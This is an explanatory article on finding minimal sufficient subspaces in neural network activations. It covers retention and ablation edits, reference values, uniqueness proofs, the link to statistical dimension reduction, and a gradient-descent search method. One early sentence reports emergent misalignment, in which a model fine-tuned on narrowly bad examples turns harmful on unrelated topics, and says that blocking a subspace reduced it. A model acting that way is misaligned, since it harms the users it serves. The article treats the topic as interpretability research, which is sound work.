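# Finding minimal functionally sufficient subspaces in neural network representations

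## What makes a subspace of a network's activations sufficient for a function?

A functionally sufficient subspace is a set of directions in a neural network's activations that is enough to preserve a chosen behaviour when a researcher removes the activity in all other directions. A minimal one is, roughly, the smallest such set. The search for these subspaces is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour.

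For each input, each layer of a neural network produces a vector, or ordered list of numbers, called its activation. In a language model, each layer produces one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Qwen3-8B, an open language model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, or dimensions. Many behaviours plausibly need far fewer. For example, whether a conclusion follows from two premises is a yes-or-no question, so the network probably doesn't need all 4,096 dimensions to represent the answer.

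A small subspace is easier to inspect and remove than a whole layer. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) searched for subspaces that carry simple logical inference. When they plotted the activations of Qwen3-8B in a two-dimensional subspace from a middle layer, a straight line separated the valid arguments from the invalid ones. Removing a subspace can also reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples can turn harmful on unrelated topics. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small subspace at three layers during fine-tuning and lifting the block before testing gave an average alignment score 59 points higher than fine-tuning without the block.

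### Activations and subspaces

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention step, and where they leave out a rescaling operation for simplicity. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the stream, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the input embedding and everything that earlier components have written.

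The individual coordinates of the residual stream vector have no special meaning. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the coordinates a meaning of their own. The residual stream has no such function, as Barez and colleagues note, so a quantity may lie along any direction. Researchers therefore look for directions and not just single neurons, which makes the search harder. A layer of n neurons has a finite number of subsets, 2ⁿ, but infinitely many directions, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Nobody can try them all, so in practice researchers use optimisation.

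A subspace consists of all linear combinations of a set of directions, and its dimension, or rank, is the number k of independent directions in the set. An orthonormal basis for the subspace is a set of k perpendicular vectors of length one. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix U, then UᵀU = I. Multiplying a d-dimensional activation h by Uᵀ gives its k coordinates within the subspace, and multiplying those by U gives a d-dimensional vector again. Together, these steps are the projection P = UUᵀ, which keeps the part of h inside the subspace and drops the rest. P depends only on the subspace and not on the choice of basis. Rotating the basis from U to UQ, where Q is a k × k rotation, leaves P unchanged because UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. A finding about a subspace is therefore not enough to determine which directions inside it are meaningful.

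### Retention and ablation

To test a subspace, a researcher runs the network up to some layer, edits the activation there, and lets the remaining layers run with their weights untouched. Retention is the edit

h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

where μ is a reference value that stands in for whatever the edit removes. It keeps the variation inside the subspace and discards all variation perpendicular to it. Ablation is the complement:

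h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ).

A subspace is sufficient for a chosen function when keeping only the part of the activations that lies in it preserves the function to within a stated tolerance on a stated set of inputs. It is necessary when ablating it destroys the function.

Suppose the later layers add the first two of three coordinates, f(h) = h₁ + h₂, and the activation is h = (3, 1, 5). The correct output is then 4. With μ = 0, the edits give the following results.

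| Edit | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 5) | 4 |
| Retain the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| Retain the first coordinate | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Ablate the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, −1, 5) | 0 |
| Ablate the third coordinate | (3, 1, 0) | 4 |

The diagonal direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is sufficient for f, though neither of the first two coordinates is sufficient alone. Retaining only the component of h along u loses the separate values 3 and 1 but keeps their sum, which is all that f depends on. This works for every h, because the output after retention is √2·(uᵀh) = h₁ + h₂.

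### What stands in for the removed part

Zero is the simplest reference value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. A vector with most of its content set to zero may be unlike any input the later layers received in training, so a failure could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information.

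The usual alternative to zero is an average activation. If every test input in the toy network happens to have h₂ = 1, retaining only the first coordinate and setting the other to zero gives an answer that is always too low by one. Using the average instead sets h₂ to 1, so the first coordinate passes as sufficient. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that replacing an activation with an average, or with the activation from another input, deletes only what varies across the chosen inputs and keeps what is constant. This can be useful for isolating a task from general grammatical processing, but it supports only the narrower claim that the subspace carries what distinguishes one input from another, given everything the inputs share.

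So the source of the average matters. Kean and Boix-Adsera averaged over neutral text that appears in none of their tasks. Their logic prompts all ask for an answer of 1 or 2, so an average over those prompts would have supplied some trace of that instruction from outside the subspace. A neutral average cannot, which makes the test harder to pass. An average can also leak information about a single prompt. Some researchers compute a separate average for each token position, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) observes that the average at the last position of the longest prompt in a dataset is that prompt's own activation, which identifies the prompt.

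Resampling replaces the removed part of an activation with the corresponding part from another real input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this differs from mean ablation, which inserts the average activation rather than averaging the effects of many insertions. Take f(h) = h₁², with h₁ equal to 1 or −1 equally often, so that the output is always 1. Mean ablation sets h₁ to 0, and the output falls to 0. Resampling sets h₁ to 1 or −1, and the output stays at 1. So h₁ counts as necessary under mean ablation but not under resampling. When the output depends on the input, resampling can be the harsher test of whether the retained subspace is sufficient, because the replacement carries evidence for a different answer that the subspace must outweigh.

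The amount of signal an ablation removes varies even when the direction and method stay the same. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the attribute they assert. It measures how far an edit moves an activation from its value on one statement towards its value on the other. On this scale, +1 is the untouched activation, 0 is the midpoint where nothing distinguishes the pair, and −1 is a full swap. Zero and mean ablation landed at different points on the scale for different prompts, so two studies that both report removing a signal may have removed quite different amounts of it.

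### Decodable, sufficient, necessary, used

The third coordinate in the toy example holds a 5, but the output never depends on it. The information is still decodable, meaning that a researcher can fit a new readout (usually a linear one, known as a probe) to recover it. Sufficiency instead depends on how the network's own later layers, with their weights fixed, use the activation.

A probe can decode information from a model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, a probe on the final-layer activations identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739 on trials where the model answered incorrectly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could recover nesting depth and distance from small transformers trained on brackets, but deleting the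 subspaces the probes had identified had little effect on the models' accuracy.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, measured the gap. They fitted an ordinary least-squares probe for the birth year of named people to the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They then took the component of the activation along the probe's direction from one person's prompt and put it into another's. This should have shifted the predicted decade of birth, but the squared error against the intended decade was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A direction trained directly on the effect of such swaps reduced the error to 6.4, although it predicted birth year about ten times worse than the probe (a squared error of 0.69 against 0.067). Some of the probe's apparent accuracy is surely overfitting, since Emneby and colleagues scored it on the same 8,000 prompts they had fitted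 it to. But the same pattern appeared in a toy transformer where they could enumerate every input up to a fixed length, so sampling noise cannot explain it there.

A sufficient subspace need not be necessary. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are always equal and positive, and let f(h) = max(h₁, h₂). With zero as the reference, either coordinate is sufficient by itself and neither is necessary, because setting one to zero leaves the output unchanged. *Discovering Functionally Sufficient Projections with Functional Component Analysis* reports small trained networks in which several mutually perpendicular projections each produce the same behaviour.

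The hardest property to establish is that the network uses a subspace in normal operation. Disuse has a precise definition. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the behavioural null-space as the set of changes v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) at every activation x under consideration, where ψ is the later computation. Any change to the toy network's third coordinate is in this set. Use is harder to show because ablation and retention can both give misleading results. Barez and colleagues caution that an ablation that does no damage doesn't show disuse, since a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. Successful retention isn't conclusive evidence of use either, because the edit can move the activation to a value it never normally takes. Grant and colleagues constructed networks in which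 such an edit activates a normally inactive pathway and still produces the expected behaviour.

### Fixing the function, the inputs and the tolerance

A claim that a subspace is sufficient has to specify the inputs it covers, and it should be tested on inputs that weren't used to find the subspace. For any single input, the direction of the activation itself is sufficient, but this is useless because the same direction can fail on other inputs. In the toy example, keeping only the component of (3, 1, 5) along (3, 1, 5)/√35 leaves the activation unchanged, so the output is still the correct 4. For the input (1, 0, 0), keeping only the component along that direction gives about 0.34 instead of 1.

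The function can be the full output distribution, the top answer, or a single internal variable. Testing an internal variable calls for interchange interventions, in which a researcher swaps part of one input's activation into another's. For full distributions, the usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose the intact model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the divergence is about 0.23 nats. A subspace can therefore preserve the top answer without preserving the distribution, and the smallest subspace that preserves an answer may well be smaller than the smallest one that preserves the model's confidence in it.

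Kean and Boix-Adsera use both measures. They fit their subspaces by minimising the divergence at the last position of the prompt, and then judge them by accuracy on held-out items, rescaled as

recovery = (retained accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance).

Barez and colleagues define a sufficiency score as the ratio of performance after the edit to performance before it, without the subtraction used in recovery. If performance means accuracy on a two-way choice, a subspace that carries no information still scores about one half on that ratio, while its recovery is zero.

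An average can also hide failures on particular inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components. They require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output at every point of a continuous region of inputs, for a fixed choice of reference values, and use verification software to prove that it does. They applied this method to vision models. Work on subspaces in language models generally uses averages over samples.

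Any sufficiency result should also include how well the network performs when the researcher retains nothing. In one model from *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated nervous systems built from maps of real neurons, the input and output connections alone reproduced most of the response, so an almost empty circuit counted as sufficient. For a subspace, the equivalent check is to set the rank to zero, which replaces every activation at the site with μ.

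### Complete and partial cuts

How much a successful edit shows depends on where it is made. In a standard transformer, everything the later layers receive about the input passes through the residual stream. If an edit retains only the subspace at one layer of the stream and at every token position, later layers can receive information about the input only through that subspace. Kean and Boix-Adsera edit the stream in this way.

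When an edit covers only one position, information can still reach the output by other paths. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the residual stream at the last token as a full bottleneck for the computation at that position, since every update there is added to it. But later attention heads can still read information from other positions, which the edit leaves unchanged. Editing the output of one attention head or MLP blocks even less, because the residual stream carries everything else past that component. If a behaviour survives when only a tiny subspace of a head's output is kept, the behaviour may simply not need that head. Other heads may also compensate for the loss, an effect that Mueller and colleagues list among the complications of studying heads one at a time.

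How much an intervention must cover to be complete depends on the architecture. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies a model with several parallel residual streams instead of one, and patches them one at a time. Information can still pass through the other streams, so a complete intervention would have to cover them all.

A complete cut of rank k passes k numbers to the later layers at each token position. With a rank-2 subspace and a 60-token prompt, the later layers receive 120 numbers, which attention can combine, so the behaviour may depend on more than two numbers.

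### Three meanings of "minimal"

In the strongest sense, a minimal sufficient subspace has the lowest dimension k at which any sufficient subspace exists. Once the function, inputs, tolerance, reference value and site are fixed, the network determines this dimension. Claiming that a dimension is the lowest means claiming that no subspace of smaller dimension is sufficient. More than one sufficient subspace may have the lowest dimension.

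Inclusion-minimality is a weaker condition. A sufficient subspace is inclusion-minimal when no smaller subspace inside it is sufficient, though a smaller sufficient subspace may exist elsewhere. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy circuit of six components whose outputs combine by exclusive-or (true when an odd number of them are true). The whole circuit computes the input x₂. One pair of components, computing x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, also produces x₂ when combined, and neither does so alone, so the pair is inclusion-minimal. But a different component computes x₂ by itself, so the pair is not the smallest sufficient set. They also show that testing removals one at a time cannot establish inclusion-minimality, because one set of three components stops working if any one is removed but works if a particular two are removed together. The check is harder for subspaces, since even a plane contains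 infinitely many lines, which cannot all be tested one by one.

Experiments usually report the smallest sufficient subspace that their search found. Kean and Boix-Adsera define their result as the lowest rank among the subspaces they fitted that reaches a chosen level of recovery. They state that this is an upper bound on the true minimum, because the optimiser may miss smaller solutions. How tight the bound is depends on how good the search is. *ApproxBrain* reports a 148-neuron walking circuit that is no longer sufficient if any one or two neurons are deleted. Most studies check much less than this, but a smaller circuit could still exist elsewhere in the model.

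## Is there always a single smallest sufficient subspace?

There is always a smallest sufficient dimension. The whole activation space is sufficient, since retaining all of it changes nothing, and dimensions are whole numbers, so some sufficient subspace must have the lowest dimension. But several different subspaces may have that dimension. A researcher who finds one of them knows how many directions are enough, but can't conclude that those particular directions are necessary. Whether the smallest subspace is unique depends on which activations the claim covers and how much error it allows.

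### Exact sufficiency on every activation

Let f(h) be the output of the later layers when the activation is h. Suppose retention must leave f exactly unchanged at every vector h, including vectors the network never produces. With zero as the reference value, this means f(h) = f(Ph) for all h. If f is differentiable, a subspace S meets this requirement exactly when, for every h, it contains the gradient ∇f(h), the vector of derivatives of f with respect to the coordinates of h.

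To prove this, suppose first that S is sufficient, and let v be any vector perpendicular to S. Adding a multiple of v to h doesn't change its projection, so

f(h + tv) = f(P(h + tv)) = f(Ph) = f(h)

for every number t. The output is constant along v, so its derivative in that direction, ∇f(h)·v, is zero. This holds for every v perpendicular to S, so the gradient lies in S. For the converse, suppose that S contains every gradient, and let w = h − Ph be the part that retention removes. On the straight path Ph + tw from Ph to h, f changes at the rate ∇f(Ph + tw)·w. That rate is zero all along the path, because w is perpendicular to S, so f(h) = f(Ph).

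The gradient span consists of all linear combinations of these gradients, so a subspace is sufficient exactly when it contains the gradient span. The gradient span is therefore the single smallest sufficient subspace, because it is sufficient and every other sufficient subspace contains it. It is also the only sufficient subspace of lowest dimension and the only inclusion-minimal one. The intersection of two sufficient subspaces is also sufficient, because both contain the gradient span. Changing the reference value makes no difference, because it moves the edited activation only in directions perpendicular to S, and f is constant along those directions.

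For f(h) = h₁ + h₂, the gradient is (1, 1, 0) everywhere, so the gradient span is the diagonal line from the earlier toy example. For f(h) = h₁h₂, the gradient is (h₂, h₁, 0), which points in different directions at different activations, so the gradient span is the plane of the first two coordinates, although the gradient at any one activation gives only a line. Anyone estimating the span needs enough sampled activations for their gradients to cover all its directions.

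The same result also follows from the behavioural null-space of Grant and colleagues, which is the set of changes that leave the output the same at every activation in a chosen set X. When X is the whole space, a subspace S is sufficient exactly when every vector perpendicular to S is in the null-space. If neither v nor w changes the output at any activation, adding v and then w doesn't change it either, so the null-space contains the sum of any two of its members. For any two sufficient subspaces, every vector perpendicular to their intersection is the sum of a vector perpendicular to the first and a vector perpendicular to the second. Both of these are in the null-space, so their sum is too, and the intersection is therefore sufficient.

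This argument uses no derivatives, so it also covers functions with kinks and functions that jump between values, such as a model's top answer. The null-space need not be a subspace. For example, if f(h) = sin(2πh₁), raising h₁ by 1 never changes the output, but raising it by one quarter can. For a differentiable f, the largest subspace inside the null-space consists of the directions perpendicular to the span of the gradients.

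### Exact sufficiency on the activations that occur

A network produces only some of the vectors in its activation space. Suppose that every activation has the form h = s(1, 1, 1), where s varies from input to input, and that the later layers again compute f(h) = h₁ + h₂, so the correct output is 2s. Retaining only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (s, s, 0), and the output is still 2s. Retaining only the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 leaves the activation unchanged, so the output is also 2s. Both lines are exactly sufficient. They meet only at zero, and retaining nothing gives an output of 0, so there is no single smallest sufficient subspace.

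Infinitely many other lines work as well. For any number t, the line along

(t² + 2 + t, t² + 2 − t, 2)

returns exactly 2s. Setting t = 0 gives the direction of (1, 1, 1), and as t grows the line approaches (1, 1, 0). At t = 1 the direction is that of (2, 1, 1), and retention produces (4s/3, 2s/3, 2s/3), whose first two coordinates also add up to 2s.

The proof for the whole space fails at its first step, which moves from h to h + tv and applies sufficiency there. Let S be the line along (1, 1, 1) and take v = (1, 0, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Unless t = 0, h + tv never occurs as an activation, so the sufficiency of S implies nothing about the output there. The output changes to 2s + t, and its gradient (1, 1, 0) lies outside S even though S is sufficient.

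The converse can also fail if the gradients come only from activations that occur. Let f(h) = h₁ + (h₂ − 1)², with h₂ equal to 1 on every input. The gradient at these activations is always (1, 0), so keeping only the first coordinate seems enough. But if the reference value is zero, this sets h₂ to 0 and makes the output too high by 1. Using the average as the reference would avoid this error, so the reference value matters again when the claim covers only some activations.

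The null-space is also no longer simply related to sufficiency. If every vector perpendicular to S is in the null-space for X, retention with a zero reference still works on X. The converse no longer holds, because retention only requires the output to stay the same when one particular vector is removed from each activation. When S is the line along (1, 1, 1), that vector is always zero, so retention works even if the later layers are sensitive to other perpendicular changes. The null-space for a restricted X may not even contain the sums of its own members. For f(h) = h₁h₂ and the single activation (0, 0), changing either coordinate alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both makes it nonzero.

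Resampling can't distinguish between the lines in the example with h = s(1, 1, 1). The output is linear in h, so swapping in the perpendicular part of another real activation leaves it at 2s, whichever line is retained. More varied inputs can distinguish between them. If the activation (1, 0, 0) also occurs, its correct output is 1. Retaining (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 1, while retaining (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives 2/3. A subspace that is sufficient on a set of inputs is also sufficient on any part of that set, so adding inputs can rule subspaces out but can't make new ones sufficient. The smallest sufficient dimension can therefore rise but not fall as inputs are added.

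### Allowing some error

Exact sufficiency on the whole space gives a unique answer, but for a real network that answer is usually the entire space. Most current transformers divide the residual stream vector by its overall size before a component reads it. A simple version is f(h) = h₁/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Changing any coordinate changes the length, so the gradients span every dimension. If all 4,096 coordinates are about equally large, setting one to zero changes the length by only about 0.01%, but exact sufficiency still requires keeping that coordinate, just as it requires keeping the first. Training also rarely produces weights that make a direction's effect exactly zero.

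Practical methods therefore set a tolerance. The two-dimensional subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera found at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B is far from exactly sufficient over all activations. Retaining it keeps accuracy on logic problems near the intact model's level but substantially increases divergence on ordinary text.

With any tolerance above zero, the smallest sufficient subspace is generally not unique. Take f(h) = h₁ in two dimensions, for activations of length at most 1. The only exactly sufficient line is the first axis. Retaining only the component along a line at an angle θ to that axis gives an error of at most sin θ. With a tolerance of 0.1, every line within about 5.7 degrees of the axis is therefore sufficient, and any two of these lines meet only at zero. More generally, if the error varies smoothly with the subspace and one subspace has an error strictly below the tolerance, all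 subspaces close enough to it are also sufficient.

The intersection of two sufficient subspaces may not be sufficient when sufficiency is only approximate. If both subspaces are exactly sufficient for every activation, a researcher can alternate between projecting onto one and the other without changing the output, and the activation approaches its projection onto the intersection. With a tolerance δ, each projection can add an error of up to δ. Two lines a few degrees apart intersect only at zero, and bringing an activation near zero takes so many projections that the bound on the total error becomes useless.

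If two subspaces are perpendicular, projecting onto one and then the other takes any activation to zero in two steps. If both subspaces are sufficient within δ on the whole space, each projection changes the output by at most δ, so the output at any activation is within 2δ of the output at zero, and the function is nearly constant. Redundant codes in trained networks, where perpendicular subspaces each preserve a behaviour that varies, can therefore pass a sufficiency test only because the test covers a restricted set of activations.

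Scoring only the top answer has a similar effect when activations stay clear of the boundary between answers. Suppose the answer is "yes" when h₁ + h₂ is positive and "no" otherwise, and the "yes" and "no" activations fill discs of radius 1 around (2, 2) and (−2, −2), respectively. Retaining any line within about 69 degrees of the diagonal gives the right answer on every input. Either coordinate axis therefore works, even though the two are perpendicular. If activations could lie anywhere in the plane, only the diagonal would preserve every answer.

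Some of this non-uniqueness is harmless, because lines within 5.7 degrees of each other support much the same description of the network, and a researcher can report the whole narrow range. Two perpendicular axes can't be reported this way, since a claim about what the first coordinate represents may be false of the second.

### The central subspace in statistics

Statisticians met the same problem in sufficient dimension reduction, which looks for a few linear combinations of predictors X that keep all the information in X about a response Y. Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, use the standard definition, in which a subspace with basis η is a dimension-reduction subspace if Y is independent of X given ηᵀX. This means that, given the coordinates ηᵀX, the rest of X adds no information about Y.

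*Fisher Lecture* (2007) defines the smallest such subspace in two ways. The first is a dimension-reduction subspace of the lowest dimension. The second is the intersection of all dimension-reduction subspaces, provided that the intersection is itself a dimension-reduction subspace. Statisticians call this second one the central subspace. It is unique whenever it exists, as *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) notes, but some regressions don't have one. Both that work and Cook and Li's assume that it exists.

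Cook and Li also define a central mean subspace, for the case where only the average of Y given X matters. It lies inside the central subspace when both exist, and it can be smaller because X can affect the spread of Y along directions that don't affect its average. If Y is the output of a network with no randomness, X determines Y, so the two subspaces are the same.

Whether a single smallest sufficient subspace exists depends on the support of X, roughly the region where the data can fall. Cook proved in his 1998 book that the intersection of two dimension-reduction subspaces is also a dimension-reduction subspace if X has a positive density on a convex region, meaning a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) restates this result and mentions a similar one for discrete data with connected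 support.

Portier and Delyon (2011), in *Test function*, give a proof for the average of Y when the data have positive density throughout a ball. They smooth the function slightly to make it continuous, then project a point alternately onto the two subspaces. A projection never moves a point further from the centre, so every step stays inside the ball and leaves the function's value unchanged. The points converge to the projection onto the intersection, and by continuity the function has the same value there as at the starting point.

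The same procedure fails for the activations s(1, 1, 1). Projecting onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (s, s, 0), which does not occur as an activation. Projecting that onto (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives (2s/3)(1, 1, 1), and the output drops from 2s to 4s/3. Each further round multiplies the output by 2/3.

The result also holds under a weaker condition than convexity. *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction for compositional data* (2025) describes this condition, which comes from *Successive direction extraction for estimating the central subspace in a multiple-index regression* (Yin, Li and Cook, 2008). Suppose Y is a function of h₁ alone and also a function of h₂ alone. A step that changes only h₂ can't change Y, because h₁ stays fixed, and a step that changes only h₁ can't change it either. If a "stairway" of such steps connects every pair of points in the data, Y is constant, so the intersection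 of the two axes, which is zero, is sufficient. When the two subspaces share some directions, the condition applies separately to each slice of the data on which the shared coordinates are fixed.

In the two-disc example, a stairway connects any two points of the same disc, but none connects the two discs, because they share no value of h₁ or h₂. The answer can therefore differ between them. If the discs lay around (2, 2) and (−2, 2) instead, a horizontal step could connect them, so separate clusters don't always break the condition.

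Data that satisfy an exact linear relation may not have a single smallest sufficient subspace. *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction for compositional data* considers proportions that add up to 1, such as the shares of different microbes in a sample. Each proportion equals 1 minus the sum of the others, so a researcher can drop any one coordinate without losing information. The subspace spanned by the remaining coordinate axes is therefore sufficient, whichever coordinate is dropped. These subspaces have only the zero vector in common, so no central subspace exists.

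Other sources of information can change the smallest subspace too. In an example from *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026), the central subspace for predicting Y from a two-dimensional X alone is the line along (1, 1). When a second predictor Z is available, the first coordinate of X is enough, so the subspace becomes the line along (1, 0), which meets the first line only at zero. The same problem arises with a partial cut in a network, because the directions that a behaviour needs at one site may depend on what information the later layers can get from elsewhere.

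The support conditions may apply only loosely to language models. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length has only finitely many possible activations, so the density condition never holds exactly. It may be a fair approximation for varied text, whose activations could spread out in most directions, but it is a worse one for a narrow task. For example, the 10,720 logic problems of Kean and Boix-Adsera all use the same instruction and combine two vocabularies, 48 sets of content, 14 sentence templates and eight argument forms. They tested their subspaces on unseen templates and on nonsense words. Such tests can rule out subspaces that fit only the training prompts, but they can't show that just one subspace remains.

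### Predicting a label and preserving an output

The statistical definition allows any method of reading Y from the retained coordinates, whereas retention relies on the network's own later layers. If h = s(1, 1, 1), the third coordinate equals s, so its axis is a dimension-reduction subspace for the output 2s. But retaining only that axis gives (0, 0, s), for which the network outputs 0.

If retention works exactly, then f(h) = f(Ph), so the retained coordinates determine the output and the subspace is also sufficient in the statistical sense. The converse holds on the whole space. If f(h) = g(Ph) for some function g and every h, then f(Ph) = g(PPh) = g(Ph) = f(h), because projecting twice is the same as projecting once. This argument fails on a restricted set of activations, since Ph may lie outside the set.

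The gap is widest for a finite set of activations. Projecting onto almost any line gives each activation a different coordinate, because two activations share a coordinate only if the line is perpendicular to the difference between them. A lookup table could then recover any label from that coordinate, so almost every line would meet the statistical definition of sufficiency for every task on those inputs. Fixing the later layers makes sufficiency on a finite dataset a demanding test.

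The target can also differ. A regression usually predicts a fact about the world, such as whether an argument is valid, while a retention test checks whether the network's own output is preserved, including its mistakes.

Training can make the two targets coincide. In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) studied networks whose first layer can pass on only a limited number of directions. They proved that the first layer of the best-fitting network spans exactly the central mean subspace if the rest of the network is large enough and the true relationship meets certain smoothness and sharpness assumptions. In a toy experiment with ten inputs, the response was the cube of x₁ − 2x₂ plus noise. For every limit from one to ten directions, the span of the first layer's directions almost contained (1, −2, 0, …, 0). However, the theorem applies to a constraint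 imposed during training and doesn't cover a search for subspaces in the middle of a finished network. Real data may also allow little reduction. On temperature forecasts for Seoul with 21 predictors, cross-validation selected 19.6 directions on average.

### Minimal sufficient statistics

A subspace keeps only linear combinations of the activation's coordinates. Minimal sufficient statistics, an older concept from statistics, don't have this limit. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019) describes a minimal sufficient statistic as a function of X that keeps all the information relevant to Y, and that would lose some of that information if it were processed further in any irreversible way.

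Such a statistic can be much smaller than any sufficient subspace. For example, the output f(h) = ‖h‖² depends only on the length of the activation, which is one number. But its gradient is 2h, which can point in any direction, so the smallest subspace that is sufficient on every activation is the whole space. A high sufficient dimension may therefore mean only that the network combines many directions nonlinearly, possibly into a single quantity.

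The minimal sufficient statistic can be unique even when the smallest sufficient subspace is not. If the activations are s(1, 1, 1) and the output is 2s, the minimal statistic is s, which is unique up to scale. The coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is √2·s, and the coordinate along (1, 1, 1)/√3 is √3·s, so these two different lines carry the same information on these inputs. Here the network's behaviour determines what it computes from the activation, but not which direction to report.

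Cvitkovic and Koliander consider the full definition too strong for machine learning because it covers every possible function. They define minimality relative to a chosen set of functions, such as those a particular network can compute. If that set contains only projections onto subspaces, their definition is close to inclusion-minimality, and the choice of set affects how large a minimal subspace is and whether there is only one.

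Which representation is minimal also depends on the loss, the measure of how bad a wrong prediction is. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) compares two inputs whose probabilities of a positive label are 0.55 and 0.95. A minimal representation merges them if the loss counts only wrong classifications, but not if it scores the predicted probabilities. When each input has one best prediction, the minimal representation groups inputs with the same best prediction, and any two minimal representations carry the same information.

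By this standard, even a one-dimensional subspace usually keeps more information than necessary. In the two-disc example, h₁ gives the right answer on every input, but it also records where the activation lies within its disc, while the minimal statistic is a single binary value.

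## How is a subspace of a chosen size learned by gradient descent?

For a trained network, researchers usually accept some error, fix a dimension k, and search for the k-dimensional subspace that changes the chosen behaviour least when only that subspace is kept. Gradient descent can't adjust k gradually, because k is a whole number. But subspaces of the same dimension vary continuously, so a researcher can start from a random one and rotate it in small steps.

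### The training loop

The researcher first freezes the network's weights, chooses a layer and picks a starting basis U. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Run a batch of prompts through the intact network and record its outputs.
2. Run the same prompts again, replacing each activation h at the chosen layer with μ + UUᵀ(h − μ).
3. Let the later layers run on the edited activations, and measure how far the new outputs are from the recorded ones. This distance is the loss.
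4. Use backpropagation, which works backwards through the later layers, to find the derivative of the loss with respect to U.
5. Change U slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and leave every other weight alone.

When k = 1, the basis is a single unit vector u. Let z = h − μ be the activation relative to the reference value, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the edited activation. The part of the gradient that can turn u is

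(u·z)g⊥ + (u·g)z⊥,

where ⊥ marks the part of a vector that is perpendicular to u. The first term depends on which directions the later layers respond to, and the second on which directions the activation has a component along.

In the toy network f(h) = h₁ + h₂ with μ = 0, suppose u starts along the first coordinate, at (1, 0, 0). For h = (3, 1, 5), the output after retention is 3 and should be 4. If the loss is half the squared error, then g = (−1, −1, 0) and the gradient is (0, −4, −5). A step downhill therefore turns u towards the second coordinate, but even more towards the third, which doesn't affect the output. This is because, for any single input, pointing u at the activation also reduces the error. Averaging over many inputs removes this unwanted turn towards the third coordinate. If the three coordinates vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, the average gradient is (0,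 −1, 0), and u turns only towards the second coordinate. When u is at an angle θ from the first axis towards the second, the average loss is (1 − sin 2θ)/2, which falls to zero at 45 degrees, where u is the sufficient diagonal direction.

When the weights are frozen, the search finds a subspace of the network as it already is. By contrast, *RouteREPA* (2026) describes a baseline that trains a 128-dimensional subspace at layer 4 of an image-generating transformer as part of the model. Later blocks receive only the part of the representation outside the subspace. Because they can adapt to this split during training, the learned subspace is partly a product of the search.

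### The minimal viable subspace method

Kean and Boix-Adsera call their version of this loop the minimal viable subspace (MVS) method. Its loss is

L(U) = E[KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_U(·|x))],

where p and p_U are the intact and retained models' probabilities for the next token after prompt x, and E is the average over the logic prompts. With the neutral-text average as μ, the edit is the same at every token position, but the loss looks only at the last one. Activations at earlier positions therefore affect the search only through what later attention layers read from them.

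The optimiser updates an unconstrained d × k matrix V, and at every step a QR decomposition turns V into U, an orthonormal basis for the subspace spanned by V's columns. Kean and Boix-Adsera ran Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, for 1,600 steps with 16 prompts per step. The learning rate fell from 0.01 along a cosine curve. They trained on at most 4,224 different prompts (48 sets of content, 11 sentence templates and eight argument forms), so the 25,600 draws must have used each prompt about six times on average.

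These settings allow large early movements. Adam's first step changes each entry of V by about the learning rate, 0.01, so a column of 4,096 entries moves a distance of about 0.01 × √4096 = 0.64. The columns start with a length of about 1, so the first step can turn them by roughly 30 degrees. Fine adjustment is possible only after the learning rate has fallen.

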